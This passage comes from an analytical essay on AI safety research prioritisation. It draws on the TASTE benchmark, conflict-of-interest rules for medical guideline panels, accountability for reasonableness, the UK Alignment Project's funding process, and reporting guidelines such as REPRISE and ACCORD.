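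That argument is weakened by ChatGPT's training on human writing, which probably includes earlier priority lists and papers by members of the panel. Its agreement may repeat existing views more than it independently confirms them. Like the bootstrap, it also can't reveal a mistake that most of the field has made.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested models on AI safety research. In each of 92 questions, the model had to pick which of two proposals for empirical safety studies experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing.

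With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing.

The human figure probably overstates how much researchers normally agree, because Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only judgments the researchers held with strong confidence. Even so, we would expect a researcher to disagree with the consensus on nearly one pair in four, which is further evidence that four raters are too few.

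A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote out very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both, and a model with access to the literature could at least check whether someone had already done the study.

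On present evidence, models shouldn't have a vote in an AI safety exercise. Running a model 1,000 times would give a very narrow confidence interval, but all the scores would still come from one model. Rudan's suggestion that AI can be a partner in every step of CHNRI is more plausible for merging duplicate ideas or finding relevant papers, where people can check the work.

A low score on TASTE doesn't prove that a model has bad judgment, because the benchmark's answers are researchers' preferences, not the results of the research. To find out who is right, someone would have to carry out both studies in each pair and have the results judged by people who don't know which study the researchers preferred. The full set would require up to 184 studies, but a funder could start with the pairs on which humans and models disagree.

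## Conflict-of-interest rules from clinical guideline panels

Adding more people to a panel doesn't help if most of them have a stake in the result. Medicine has detailed conflict-of-interest rules for clinical guideline panels, which review the evidence on a condition and recommend treatments to doctors. The few experts on each panel can affect the care of many patients, so drug companies have a reason to want their support.

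A conflict of interest is a financial or intellectual stake that could sway a panel member's judgment. Whether a stake counts depends on the task. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an orthopaedic surgeon who owns stock in a maker of artificial hips. The surgeon has a conflict when writing a guideline on hip arthritis, but not when reviewing a paper on diabetic foot ulcers. The paper treats a conflict as a risk factor, not as evidence of wrongdoing.

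Financial conflicts include shares, consulting fees and research funding. An intellectual conflict is an attachment to a theory or method, often one's own. The two are hard to separate in practice, as the EXCEL trial shows. It compared stents, which cardiologists insert, with bypass surgery for disease of the left main coronary artery. After five years the two groups did not differ on the main outcome, but more of the stent patients had died. The manuscript played this down, the chair of the trial's surgical committee resigned, and the European heart surgeons' association withdrew from a joint guideline. Cardiologists had a professional reason to prefer stents, and the stents' manufacturer had also sponsored the trial and employed some of its authors.

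Some scholars doubt that an intellectual stake is a conflict of interest. People can't give up their training the way they can sell their shares, and a ban on prior opinions would leave nobody eligible to serve on a panel. Guideline organisations therefore tend to prohibit certain financial interests and try to balance intellectual ones.

### What the rules require

The Institute of Medicine (2011), which then advised the US on health, set standards that WHO later adapted. In 2015, the Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline developers, issued nine principles. The American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015) sets out the main ones. WHO's staff manual contains binding rules, and a WHO handbook explains how to apply them.

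| Clause | Institute of Medicine | Guidelines International Network | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | In writing, before selection | Public and easy to find | Before any contribution, with a summary in the guideline |
| Investments | Members sell them | No separate clause | Over $5,000 in a maker of the product rules a person out |
| Chair | No conflicts | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts, or else a co-chair without any leads | No financial conflicts, and no others if possible |
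| Members with conflicts | None if possible, at most a minority | Every effort to have none | At most a minority |
| Final decision | No separate clause | Nobody with a direct financial conflict takes part | Members with a partial conflict leave the room |
| Funders | No role | No separate clause | No commercial money |

The Institute of Medicine asks panel members to disclose current and planned activities, including intellectual and institutional ones as well as financial ones, and to explain how a conflict could affect particular recommendations. The WHO handbook tells staff to check each form against the expert's CV. It also warns that disclosing a conflict isn't enough to manage it, so staff must choose between taking no further action, restricting the person's role and keeping them off the panel.

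Under the 2011 standards, divestment means that members sell investments that they or their families hold in affected companies, and stay off those companies' advisory boards. WHO also rules out people who hold a patent on a product that the guideline may recommend, or whose partner or child works for its manufacturer. According to the handbook, no evidence supports the $5,000 threshold or any other, and even small gifts can change behaviour. The handbook also applies the limit inconsistently. In one of its model disclosures, a doctor with more than $5,000 in a company that makes an antiviral drug stayed on the panel and missed only the work on antivirals.

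Rules are stricter for chairs because they have more discretion and may help to choose the other members. A chair with a strong view can recruit people who share it, which critics call committee stacking. *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, a study of guidelines from the peak of opioid prescribing, flagged six for leaving likely dissenters off their panels. Fewer than 10% of the members of those panels had expertise in addiction. A panel like this could meet every rule on financial independence and still be one-sided.

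Recusal means staying out of part of the work. WHO requires members with a partial conflict to be absent for the topics concerned and withholds the related documents from them. Company employees may supply information that a panel can't get elsewhere, if every interested company gets the same chance. They may never attend a meeting that decides the final recommendations.

Rules on people's own research vary more. WHO advises staff to consider limiting the role of anyone who wrote a key study, particularly when there are few studies. For *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society*, members who had written a paper used as evidence could not vote at the consensus conference. Cochrane lets reviewers work on a review that includes their own studies, but other people must decide whether to include those studies and how far to trust them.

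A more lenient example is *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults*, a European guideline that its two sponsoring societies approved in November 2025. Members did not appraise their own studies and knew about one another's relevant conflicts during discussions, but the managers saw no need to stop anyone from voting. They collected declarations in 2020 and updated them in March 2025, whereas WHO lets members update theirs at every meeting.

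### Whether conflicts change recommendations

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of studies that compared recommendations made with and without conflicts, and measured the difference as a relative risk. If 40% of guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that about 50% of those with conflicts did.

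| Conflict and type of document | Sample | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Financial, advisory committee reports | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Financial, opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Financial, narrative reviews | 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| Financial, all four types | the above combined | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |
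| Financial, individual committee votes | 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07–1.21 |
| Radiologist on a breast screening guideline | 12 guidelines | 2.10 | 0.92–4.77 |

The interval for guidelines runs from 7% fewer favourable recommendations to 69% more, so that result alone can't rule out no effect. The combined interval does exclude no effect, but Nejstgaard and colleagues decided to run that analysis after planning the study. The most precise estimate comes from individual votes and is modest, with conflicted members about 14% more likely to vote for approval.

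These are associations, and 15 of the 21 studies in the review didn't adequately account for other differences between the documents, such as which drugs they covered. A company may also hire doctors who already like its product, in which case the payment didn't create their opinion, though a panel full of such doctors would still favour the product. However, 11 studies relied only on what authors had disclosed, so they probably counted some people with conflicts as having none, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

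There is much less evidence on intellectual conflicts. The breast screening result comes from a single study of 12 guidelines, and radiologists have a financial interest in screening as well as an intellectual one. The 2026 review by Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues found that studies of non-financial interests were still few, observational and rarely replicated.

Two of the rules are sensible but rest on judgment, with no direct evidence to support them. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between documents where most authors had financial conflicts and those where a minority did, though they had too little data to be sure. None of their studies could test whether a chair's conflicts matter more than an ordinary member's.

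Some evidence supports strict policies as a whole. In *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016) surveyed medical organisations about 18 possible safeguards. For each additional safeguard, an organisation's guidelines had 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products (interval 5–14%) and 32% more against them (9–60%). If that pattern held throughout, five more safeguards would be associated with about 38% fewer favourable recommendations. Organisations with many safeguards may be more sceptical of patented products anyway, and the study didn't check which recommendations were right.

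### How often panels break the rules

Of the 60 organisations that described their policies to Campsall and colleagues, 41 said that most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. But 25 of those 41 had published a guideline for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. The guidelines dated from 2012 and the survey began in December 2013, so a few organisations may have adopted the rule in between. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with violations.

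Institutions were worse than individuals at disclosing their own ties. At least 63% of the 95 organisations in the study took money from biomedical companies, but only 1% of their guidelines mentioned such a relationship.

Individuals also fail to disclose conflicts of interest. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* looked at 45 Danish guidelines. Only one had a conflict-of-interest statement, which covered three authors. The researchers found conflicts for another 132, bringing the total to 53% of all authors. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. If a rule relies on self-disclosure, someone therefore needs to check the disclosures.

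### What exclusion costs

The main objection to strict rules is that they exclude the people who know most. A surgeon who has done an operation 2,000 times knows things about it that aren't in the trials, but also earns a living from it. The Institute of Medicine accepts that some panels can't do their work without such specialists. Excluding people for their beliefs or experience can also make a panel less diverse.

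Panels usually compromise by letting experts with conflicts advise but not vote. In the network's version, as the American College of Physicians describes it, these experts may join the discussion of individual topics if the panel hears a balance of opinion. WHO's guidelines on experts' conflicts permit partial exclusion only so that the other members can hear from the best-qualified experts while keeping those experts' possible bias in mind.

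Barring a conflicted expert from voting works less well if the expert stays for the whole discussion. A respected specialist can persuade the panel without casting a vote, and Dalkey distrusted meetings because of this sort of influence. An anonymous online exercise can avoid most of it. The specialist writes a page on what the field has achieved and what more money would buy, someone with a different view writes a reply, and the panel reads both before rating.

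Losing specialists' votes may harm an AI safety panel more than it harms a guideline panel. Members of guideline panels usually have a systematic review, so a careful outsider can follow the evidence. Someone estimating what $10 million would achieve in interpretability has to rely much more on unwritten experience of which projects fail and why.

### The interests on an AI safety panel

An AI company employee's salary and shares may depend on the results of AI safety research. WHO's $5,000 limit would probably exclude many such employees. How these interests would bias their ratings is harder to predict than in medicine. Employees might favour research on monitoring because it would help their company sell AI agents, and give lower ratings to tests that could delay a release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet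 regulatory standards, and may therefore invest too little in finding hidden capabilities.

Grants are another interest. Researchers who hope for a grant have a reason to rate highly whatever they would apply to work on, and perhaps whatever the funder already likes. O'Brien and colleagues discuss existing funding for four of their leading areas, and mention Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, in all four. It had paid out $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents and planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of safety research. Five respondents who favoured research on dangerous capabilities wrote that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent. They may well be right, but researchers who wanted grants would also have a reason to write this.

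The third interest is a person's own research area. The 2025 survey invited people who had written example papers and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew, so many ratings probably came from people judging whether their own work deserved another $10 million.

This affects one of the survey's more encouraging findings. All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues consider a strong signal for funders. But we would expect this result from specialists rating their own fields, whether or not those fields deserve more money, because people seldom spend years on a problem they think is unimportant or hopeless.

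O'Brien and colleagues hoped that asking everyone to stick to their expertise would make any bias more uniform across areas. But some areas may have had a larger share of specialists among their raters than others. Suppose two areas both deserve a 4 on each question, and specialists rate their own area 0.4 higher. If all the first area's raters are specialists, it scores 4.4 × 4.4 = 19.4. If only a quarter of the second area's raters are specialists, it scores 4.1 × 4.1 = 16.8. The 2.6-point gap is more than half the difference between the first- and fifteenth-place scores in the survey.

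The survey was anonymous, so its organisers couldn't check whether this happened. The bias could run the other way, since people who have struggled with a problem for years may be the most pessimistic about solving it.

### A draft rule

This rule borrows from the guideline panels but keeps specialists' ratings, because throwing them away would waste information:

1. Everyone involved, including the organisers, declares their employers, shares in AI companies, grants and research areas for the past three years, plus any jobs or grants they are seeking. They also declare the jobs and shares of close family.
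2. An administrator who rates nothing checks a random sample of the forms against CVs and public grant lists. The organisers publish their own interests and the chair's by name. For raters, they publish only how many in each area have each type of interest.
3. A person is an insider in an area if they have worked on it, published on it, or held or sought a grant for it in those three years. Insiders brief the panel in writing and rate the area, but the main score leaves out their ratings.
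4. Employees and shareholders of AI companies count as insiders for any area whose results could delay or restrict their company's products.
5. An area needs at least five outsiders' ratings to get a rank.
6. The chair has no shares in AI companies and no grant from a funder that plans to use the results. If no suitable person qualifies, a co-chair who does qualify runs the scoring.
7. Funders may set the question and the budget, but they don't choose the raters or the areas.
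8. If someone hid an interest, the administrator moves their ratings to the right group, recalculates the list and publishes the change.

A grant from a major funder doesn't disqualify anyone from rating unrelated areas, because that rule might leave few experienced researchers. The published counts would at least show if nearly everyone who rated an area highly depended on the same source of money. In small groups the counts could identify people, so the administrator should report a count of one or two as "fewer than three".

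Outsiders should come from neighbouring fields, not from the general public. Someone who builds monitors for AI agents can judge whether progress in interpretability would help their work, even if they have never published on interpretability. Five outsiders for each of 105 areas would give 525 assessments, slightly fewer than the 546 that the 2025 survey collected. The organisers would have to assign outsiders to areas, because people who choose for themselves will mostly pick their own subject. Five per area is a bare minimum, and the ranking would still be imprecise.

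### Comparing insiders with outsiders

With both sets of ratings, organisers could measure how much people favour their own areas. Simply comparing the two averages would be misleading, because insiders may work in better areas or may be more generous in general. A model can separate these effects:

rating = quality of the area + generosity of the rater + insider effect + random error

To see how it works, suppose one researcher works on interpretability and another on access control, and each rates the importance of both:

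| Invented ratings | Interpretability | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | 5 | 3 |
| Access control researcher | 4 | 4 |

The first researcher rates interpretability 2 points higher than access control, and the second rates them equally. If interpretability really is better by some amount, the first gap is that amount plus the insider effect, and the second is that amount minus the insider effect. The difference between the gaps is twice the insider effect, so the insider effect is 1 point. After removing that effect, interpretability is 1 point better than access control.

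Real ratings are noisier, but this comparison can pool ratings from every area. With 273 insider and 273 outsider ratings and a standard deviation of 0.8, the insider effect would have a standard error of about 0.8 × √(2 ÷ 273) = 0.07. A bias of 0.2 points would show up fairly clearly, even though the survey can't separate first place from fifth. The true standard error would be somewhat larger, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar.

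O'Brien and colleagues may be able to do a rough version with the existing data by comparing respondents who picked a single category with those who picked several, assuming the first group contains more people rating their own speciality. The number of categories picked is a weak proxy, since some specialists have broad interests, but the analysis would take an afternoon.

An insider effect wouldn't prove that insiders are wrong, since they may know about promising results that outsiders haven't seen. Outsiders also have a stake, because they compete for the same grants and gain if other areas score badly. An analysis could separate out the ratings of people who left an area more than three years ago, since they know the work but have no current grant to protect. If their ratings match the outsiders', self-interest becomes a more likely explanation for the gap, although some of them will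 have left because they lost faith in the work.

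## Accountability for reasonableness: when a priority list is legitimate

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still produce a list that many people reject, because people disagree about what the money should achieve. *Limits to Health Care* (1997), by the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, addresses this problem for health insurers, which have to refuse to pay for some treatments that would help. Some people want to put the sickest patients first, even when the same money would do more good for others. Some would let small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few. No theory of justice settles these questions to everyone's satisfaction.

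Several countries set up commissions to write principles for rationing. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) cites the criticism that these principles were too general and unclear to use. Daniels and Sabin thought people could agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. The result of a fair process is legitimate, meaning people have good reason to accept it even if they would have decided differently.

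AI safety funders face the same kind of disagreement, for example over whether a small chance of human extinction should come ahead of the harms AI already causes.

### Four conditions and a fifth

Accountability for reasonableness, Daniels and Sabin's standard of fair process, has four conditions: relevance, publicity, revision and enforcement (*Accountability for reasonableness*, 2008). *Challenges to fair decision-making processes in the context of health care services*, a study from Tanzania, reports that Gibson and colleagues later proposed adding empowerment. The last column of the table below suggests how a research funder could meet each condition.

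| Condition | What it demands | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant | Announce the criteria in advance and tie each decision to them |
| Publicity | Decisions and reasons that everyone affected can read | Publish a paragraph on why each area did or didn't get money |
| Revision and appeals | A way to challenge decisions and change them | Let someone who didn't make the decision consider new evidence |
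| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation of the process | Have an outsider check the other conditions and publish the findings |
| Empowerment | Smaller differences in power between participants | Train and pay lay members, and use a facilitator |

Fair-minded people are those who look for terms they can justify to one another. They can agree that a reason is relevant without agreeing on how much it should count. If a funder refuses a grant because the project would use up its whole budget, even someone who would have spent the money anyway can accept that reason as relevant. They would not accept as relevant that the applicant once criticised the funder's chair.

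### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the relevance condition excludes very little. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, gives the example of NICE, which decides which drugs Britain's health service must cover. Daniels has described NICE as a success for the framework. NICE can weigh a drug's cost-effectiveness against the severity of the disease, how innovative the drug is, and whether it helps children, disadvantaged groups or people near the end of life. All of these are relevant, but the framework doesn't say how much each should count. Badano argues that decision-makers will fall back on intuition, and that intuitions can conceal vested interests because nobody can check them. On an AI safety panel, a member who wants a grant for interpretability could give the same reasons as one who simply believes in it.

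Daniels replies in *Just health* that he never expected a fair process to produce agreement on reasons. The panel may have to vote, but it should deliberate first, so that even the losers can see that the winners' reasons were relevant. He had also argued in 2000 that panels can work out their reasons as they face real cases.

That reply is stronger if someone checks the cases against one another, as *The ethical canary* (Charlton and DiStefano, 2024) proposes. Suppose a funder rejects one proposal because it would take five years, then accepts a similar one that would take six. Either the funder had another reason that it didn't give, or it applied its rule inconsistently. Charlton and DiStefano treat inconsistency as a warning sign, but they accept that a funder could be consistent and still act immorally.

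Another objection is that a fair process can approve an unjust result. Charlton and DiStefano contrast priority setting with a coin toss, where a fair toss is enough to make the outcome fair because heads is morally no better than tails. Some ways of sharing out health care are better than others. In an invented example, a sum of money could give 1,000 people six more weeks of healthy life each, or ten people ten more years each. The first option adds about 115 years in total and the second adds 100. A panel that cared mostly about total benefit would choose the first, and could still meet all four conditions. Badano thinks it is seriously unfair to ask a few individuals to give up so much for the sake of a group.

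Daniels and Sabin answer that general requirements of justice limit what a panel may decide, for example by forbidding discrimination. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, calls this "constrained pure procedural justice", meaning that whatever a fair process produces within the limits is fair. This answer is only partial, because a ban on discrimination wouldn't help the ten patients. But people who can't agree on a complete ranking can often agree on a few things to rule out, so the limits are worth writing down before the panel starts.

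The framework also relies on discussion, which favours people who are good at it. *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health* reports that members of guidance groups made twice as many comments about unequal contributions to their meetings as about equal ones, and that several thought patients' representatives had the least influence. The chairs, who were responsible for giving everyone a chance to speak, were more likely to think contributions were equal.

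*Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* measured each person's share of the contributions in 41 groups. In one group of 15, a single person made 34% of the contributions, about five times an equal share. Group size seems to affect participation. Everyone spoke in the 13 groups with fewer than ten people, but in 13 of the 28 larger groups at least one person's share rounded to zero. This supports the James Lind Alliance's practice of splitting its workshops into small groups, although people who talk a lot don't always get their way.

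The empowerment condition is an attempt to fix this problem, and so more or less concedes the objection. *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* recommends a chair or facilitator who draws out everyone's views and puts them to the others. Having more lay members may also help. Daniels mentions a study of committees on new medical technologies, in which the one lay member of the heart committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. Time and money also matter, as *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* found in Kenya. The panel had legal standing and political support, but a 60-day deadline limited how far members could use their expertise, and a lack of funds restricted meetings with outsiders.

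### Three research agendas in Panama

Romero and Quental (2014), in *Research for better health*, used the four original conditions to judge three exercises that set health research priorities in Panama:

| Exercise | Who decided | Relevance | Publicity | Revision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 plan | 6 researchers | Met | Failed | Met | Failed |
| 2007 workshop | 65 people from government, research and civil society | Met | Failed | Failed | Failed |
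| 2010–2014 plan | 13 commission members | Met | Failed | Partly met | Failed |

The government approved the first plan without consulting the public or other scientists. An external review then called for a more systematic exercise, which led to the 2007 workshop. The workshop was much larger, but the health ministry had 25 of the 65 places, while the social security fund, which provides care for over 60% of the population, had one and the national cancer hospital had none. Officials left the workshop's results out of the plan then in force, although the next commission added them to its own list. That commission also worked in private. Outside evaluators later reviewed how well the government had carried out its plan, but not how the commission had chosen the topics.

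Romero and Quental contrast this with Brazil, where 510 professionals drafted an agenda and the health ministry put it online for 45 days of public comment. A national conference with 431 delegates then approved it.

Panama's pass marks for relevance look generous. Romero and Quental gave them for using evidence and clear criteria, so a group of six researchers could pass even though five came from the same institute. Other evaluators have been much stricter. *Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals* reports that every study that applied the framework to a hospital found that the hospital failed on relevance, because politics, personal relationships and powers of persuasion also influenced decisions, and because hospitals often left out frontline staff and the public. By that standard, all three of Panama's exercises might have failed too. The critics are therefore right that the condition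 is vague, and anyone using it should define in advance what counts as a pass.

Romero was also an insider. She had been acting director of one of the two institutes that together received 78% of Panama's public grants for health research. She knew the system well, but a second assessor from outside it would have been useful.

### How research differs from health care

Daniels and Sabin designed their conditions for treatment decisions. Millum, Sandman and Pinxten (2024), in *Ethics and health research priority setting*, reviewed 89 documents and found that several assumed the conditions also apply to research. They found little discussion of how research differs from care, or of how to answer the framework's critics when it is applied to research.

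A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a drug knows what she has lost and can appeal, but when a funder turns down a study, the people it might have helped usually never find out. Most appeals to funders will therefore come from researchers who want the grant, so a funder also needs someone to argue for the people who would benefit.

It is also harder to say in advance that research is irrelevant. In an example from one document in the review, scientists sequenced the genome of a mouse leukaemia virus as part of a cancer programme, and years later the sequence helped others to classify HIV. The lack of a foreseeable use is therefore a weaker reason for refusing a study than for refusing a treatment, though a funder can't pay for everything that might turn out to be useful.

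Millum and colleagues found near-universal agreement on two goals, improving health or well-being and sharing the benefits fairly. But the documents they reviewed didn't directly address how much of one to give up for the other. Many focused on who should take part. Millum and colleagues suggest first asking why a group should take part, because the answer affects what its role should be. Some people have knowledge the panel needs. Others can help get the results used, and some may have a right to a say whatever they contribute.

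In AI safety, security engineers belong in the first group, and an interview might be enough to learn what they know. Companies that would have to adopt the results belong in the second. Members of the public have a claim to the third kind of role because they bear the risks, and consulting them without giving them any influence wouldn't satisfy that claim.

The review was part of a WHO project that produced ethics guidance in 2025. *The imperative to embed ethics in health research priority-setting* (Millum, Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) summarises the guidance's four principles: getting the most social value from research, respecting special obligations (such as a government's duties to its residents), assessing the risks to others, and following fair procedures. The guidance also says that the effort spent on setting priorities should be proportional to the stakes. Millum and colleagues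 add that many funders don't report how they choose their priorities.

### Testing the UK's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched it in 2025 with partners from government, industry and philanthropy. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications.

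The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Fair-minded people would probably accept all five criteria, so the fund does well on the relevance condition. None of the five names refers to how much harm the research might prevent or who would benefit, although reviewers may have considered both under "relevance". Medical funders have the same gap. Few of the largest public and non-profit funders explicitly tell reviewers to consider the size of the health problem or which populations would benefit, according to an analysis cited by Millum and colleagues.

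**Publicity.** The method is largely public. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two stages of selection and the assessment criteria, and the institute also described how expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. But the criteria don't show why each of the roughly 740 unsuccessful proposals was rejected. Individual feedback, which the applicants' *Clarification Questions V1.0* covers, can help applicants improve, but because it is private, the public can't learn from it why one line of research got money and another didn't. A short public note on each research area could explain this without embarrassing anyone.

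Fast review may limit how good the reasons for decisions can be. The official call, *The Alignment Project*, scheduled the first-stage results for one week after the application deadline of 10 September 2025. At that pace, reviewers would have had to get through more than 110 applications a day.

**Revision and appeals.** The call's timetable runs from the deadline to the first project meeting with no stage for appeals. The institute does change its rules in response to complaints. In *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, about another of its funds, it announced that researchers would get monthly payments instead of waiting until their projects ended. This revises the process but doesn't help an applicant who thinks reviewers misread her proposal.

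Offering full appeals to 740 applicants would be disproportionate, but the institute could accept appeals on narrow grounds, such as a factual error or a reviewer's undeclared conflict of interest. Researchers whose whole field falls outside a call would have no rejection to appeal, so the institute could also invite written challenges to its research agenda before each round and publish its answers.

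**Enforcement.** The institute is part of a government department, so it must answer freedom of information requests, and a rejected applicant could in principle ask a court to review the decision. Courts mostly check whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it chose good research. The moderation board may catch reviewers' mistakes, but it helps make the decisions, so it can't be an independent check on them. An outsider could provide that check by auditing, say, 20 rejected applications a year.

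OpenAI's contribution is one thing an auditor should look at. The company provided £5.6 million of the £27 million available, or 21%, and it has an interest in which safety problems get attention. The institute published the figure, as it should. An auditor could confirm whether OpenAI had any say in choosing the projects.

**Empowerment.** The institute helped shortlisted applicants with their plans and budgets, and the call set aside four weeks for them to work with a research sponsor. This support should help researchers who are new to AI safety or to writing grant proposals. But it came after the first stage had eliminated seven out of eight applicants, presumably including many who needed it most.

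### A survey informs, but a funder decides

O'Brien and colleagues collected opinions and did not allocate funding. They owe readers an honest account of whom they asked and how they calculated the scores, but they don't owe people who work in low-ranked areas a chance to appeal. A funder who acts on the ranking does owe those people reasons. An appendix published by the National Academies applies the same distinction to summary measures of a population's health, which can be a useful input to a fair process even when they are imperfect.

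Access control's 44th place in the survey is therefore a poor reason for refusing to fund it. A funder with $10 million could instead cite the respondents' doubts about what that sum would achieve, which a specialist could then try to rebut. A funder with $100 million and ten years to spend it would need a different reason.

Private donors also owe some account of their choices, even though they are spending their own money. Daniels and Sabin's original argument was about insurers, many of them private companies, and Millum and colleagues found that writers on the question generally think both public and private funders have obligations. A charity can still limit itself to its mission. If it supports only interpretability, it needn't explain to other fields why it turned them away, but it should explain how it chooses between interpretability projects. The duty is stronger for a funder that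 pays for most of a field, because its refusal may end a line of work, while applicants turned down by a small donor can try elsewhere.

### When reasons can stay secret

Daniels wrote in 2000 that there "must be no secrets where justice is involved", because people shouldn't have to accept decisions that affect their well-being without knowing the grounds. In AI security, though, publishing the grounds could hurt the same people. Suppose a funder supports work on one brand of security hardware because a private test found a flaw that thieves could use to steal model weights. If the funder published that reason, thieves would learn where to look. Most people at risk would probably rather wait for an explanation until the flaw was fixed.

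The same applies to some rejections. WHO advises priority-setters to assess the risks of dual-use research, which people could use for harm as well as good. A funder may fairly refuse a proposal because its results would help attackers, but explaining exactly how they would help would defeat the purpose of refusing it.

But secrecy also makes it easier to hide bad reasons. If vested interests can hide behind intuitions, as Badano fears, they can hide even better behind security, because outsiders can't ask questions. A funder could reduce this risk with four rules:

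1. Publish in advance which kinds of reason can stay secret. Embarrassment and commercial advantage don't qualify.
2. Publish every decision with at least a general reason, such as "protects model weights", and count how many decisions relied on secret details.
3. Let an independent reviewer with security clearance read the full reasons and hear appeals.
4. Release the details after two years unless the reviewer agrees to a delay.

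Few decisions should need this treatment. For example, a funder that turns down a study of how office workers check an AI system's output has no reason to worry about attackers reading its explanation. If a funder keeps a third of its reasons secret, the reviewer should ask whether the first rule is too loose.

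## Reporting guidelines for priority-setting studies: REPRISE, CREDES and ACCORD

A funder who cites a ranking to justify a decision needs to know how the ranking was made, but authors often don't explain. *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)* (Tong, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 36 priority-setting studies from Iran, 22 of which listed priorities without describing any method. In another review, on chronic childhood diseases, only 50 of 84 studies explained how they collected and ranked topics.

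A reporting guideline is a checklist of what authors should include when they write up a study. Following one makes a study easier to check, but doesn't make it sound. For example, an organiser who let ten friends choose the research priorities could still complete every item honestly. Readers would then know to ignore those priorities, whereas without the details they couldn't tell them from a careful panel's.

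Authors can complete a checklist that didn't exist when they did the research. *A clinical research priority setting study*, on methamphetamine and other drugs in Australia, was finished before REPRISE came out, and the researchers filled in the checklist afterwards. Reviewers therefore need a separate tool to judge the method. *International research priority setting exercises in stroke* used REPRISE to assess reporting and a list of nine themes of good practice to assess conduct.

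### What the three guidelines cover

| | CREDES (2017) | REPRISE (2019) | ACCORD (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Delphi studies, originally for guidance on palliative care | Health research priority setting that directly involves stakeholders | Any method of reaching consensus in health |
| Basis | Review of 30 Delphi studies | 26 frameworks and reviews, with a pilot on 30 priority-setting studies | Review of 18 studies, then a three-round Delphi |
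| Contents | Advice on conduct as well as reporting | 31 items in 10 domains | 35 items |
| Particular strengths | Piloting materials, avoiding bias, outside review | Checks for existing answers, plans for use, evaluation | Registration, voting rules, departures from the protocol |

Tong and colleagues took the REPRISE items from the 26 frameworks and reviews. They also found 455 priority-setting studies, chose 30 varied ones and had two people check each against the draft. They held no Delphi vote and didn't drop items for seeming unimportant. The list is therefore thorough, but it doesn't show which omissions are serious. Leaving out whether participants received travel expenses counts as one missing item, the same as leaving out how many people took part.

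REPRISE covers only exercises that involve stakeholders directly, so it applies to an evidence and gap map only if a panel also ranks the gaps. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits some influences on group decisions, such as group size and the time available.

Jünger, Payne and colleagues wrote *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care* to address faults they found in 30 published studies. Ten used a "modified" Delphi, but only two of those specified the modification. Two of the 30 reported a single round, which makes them ordinary surveys. Eight didn't explain how the answers from one round shaped the next. CREDES therefore tells researchers to justify any changes to the method and to decide beforehand what to do if the panel doesn't agree. It also warns that agreement doesn't prove an answer correct, and that lasting disagreement can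 be informative.

ACCORD has a wider scope. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, invited 133 people to vote on draft items, and 51 completed the third round. An item needed at least 80% support in two rounds. The item on the role of patients and the public failed, with 87.5%, 73.1% and 76.0% support across the three rounds. The steering committee voted unanimously to restore it because patients now commonly take part in exercises such as priority setting.

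Gattrell and colleagues published the votes and the committee's reason, so readers can debate whether the committee was right or overruled its own panel.

All three guidelines cover how organisers chose the panel and what the panel did. CREDES and ACCORD both cover the definition of consensus, while the closest item in REPRISE is the rule for dropping topics. Researchers reporting a Delphi study of research priorities would do best to use REPRISE for the study's purpose and the plans for using its results, and ACCORD for the voting. Neither REPRISE nor ACCORD has an item on access to the raw data. Researchers should add one, because outsiders need the individual ratings to test how stable a ranking is.

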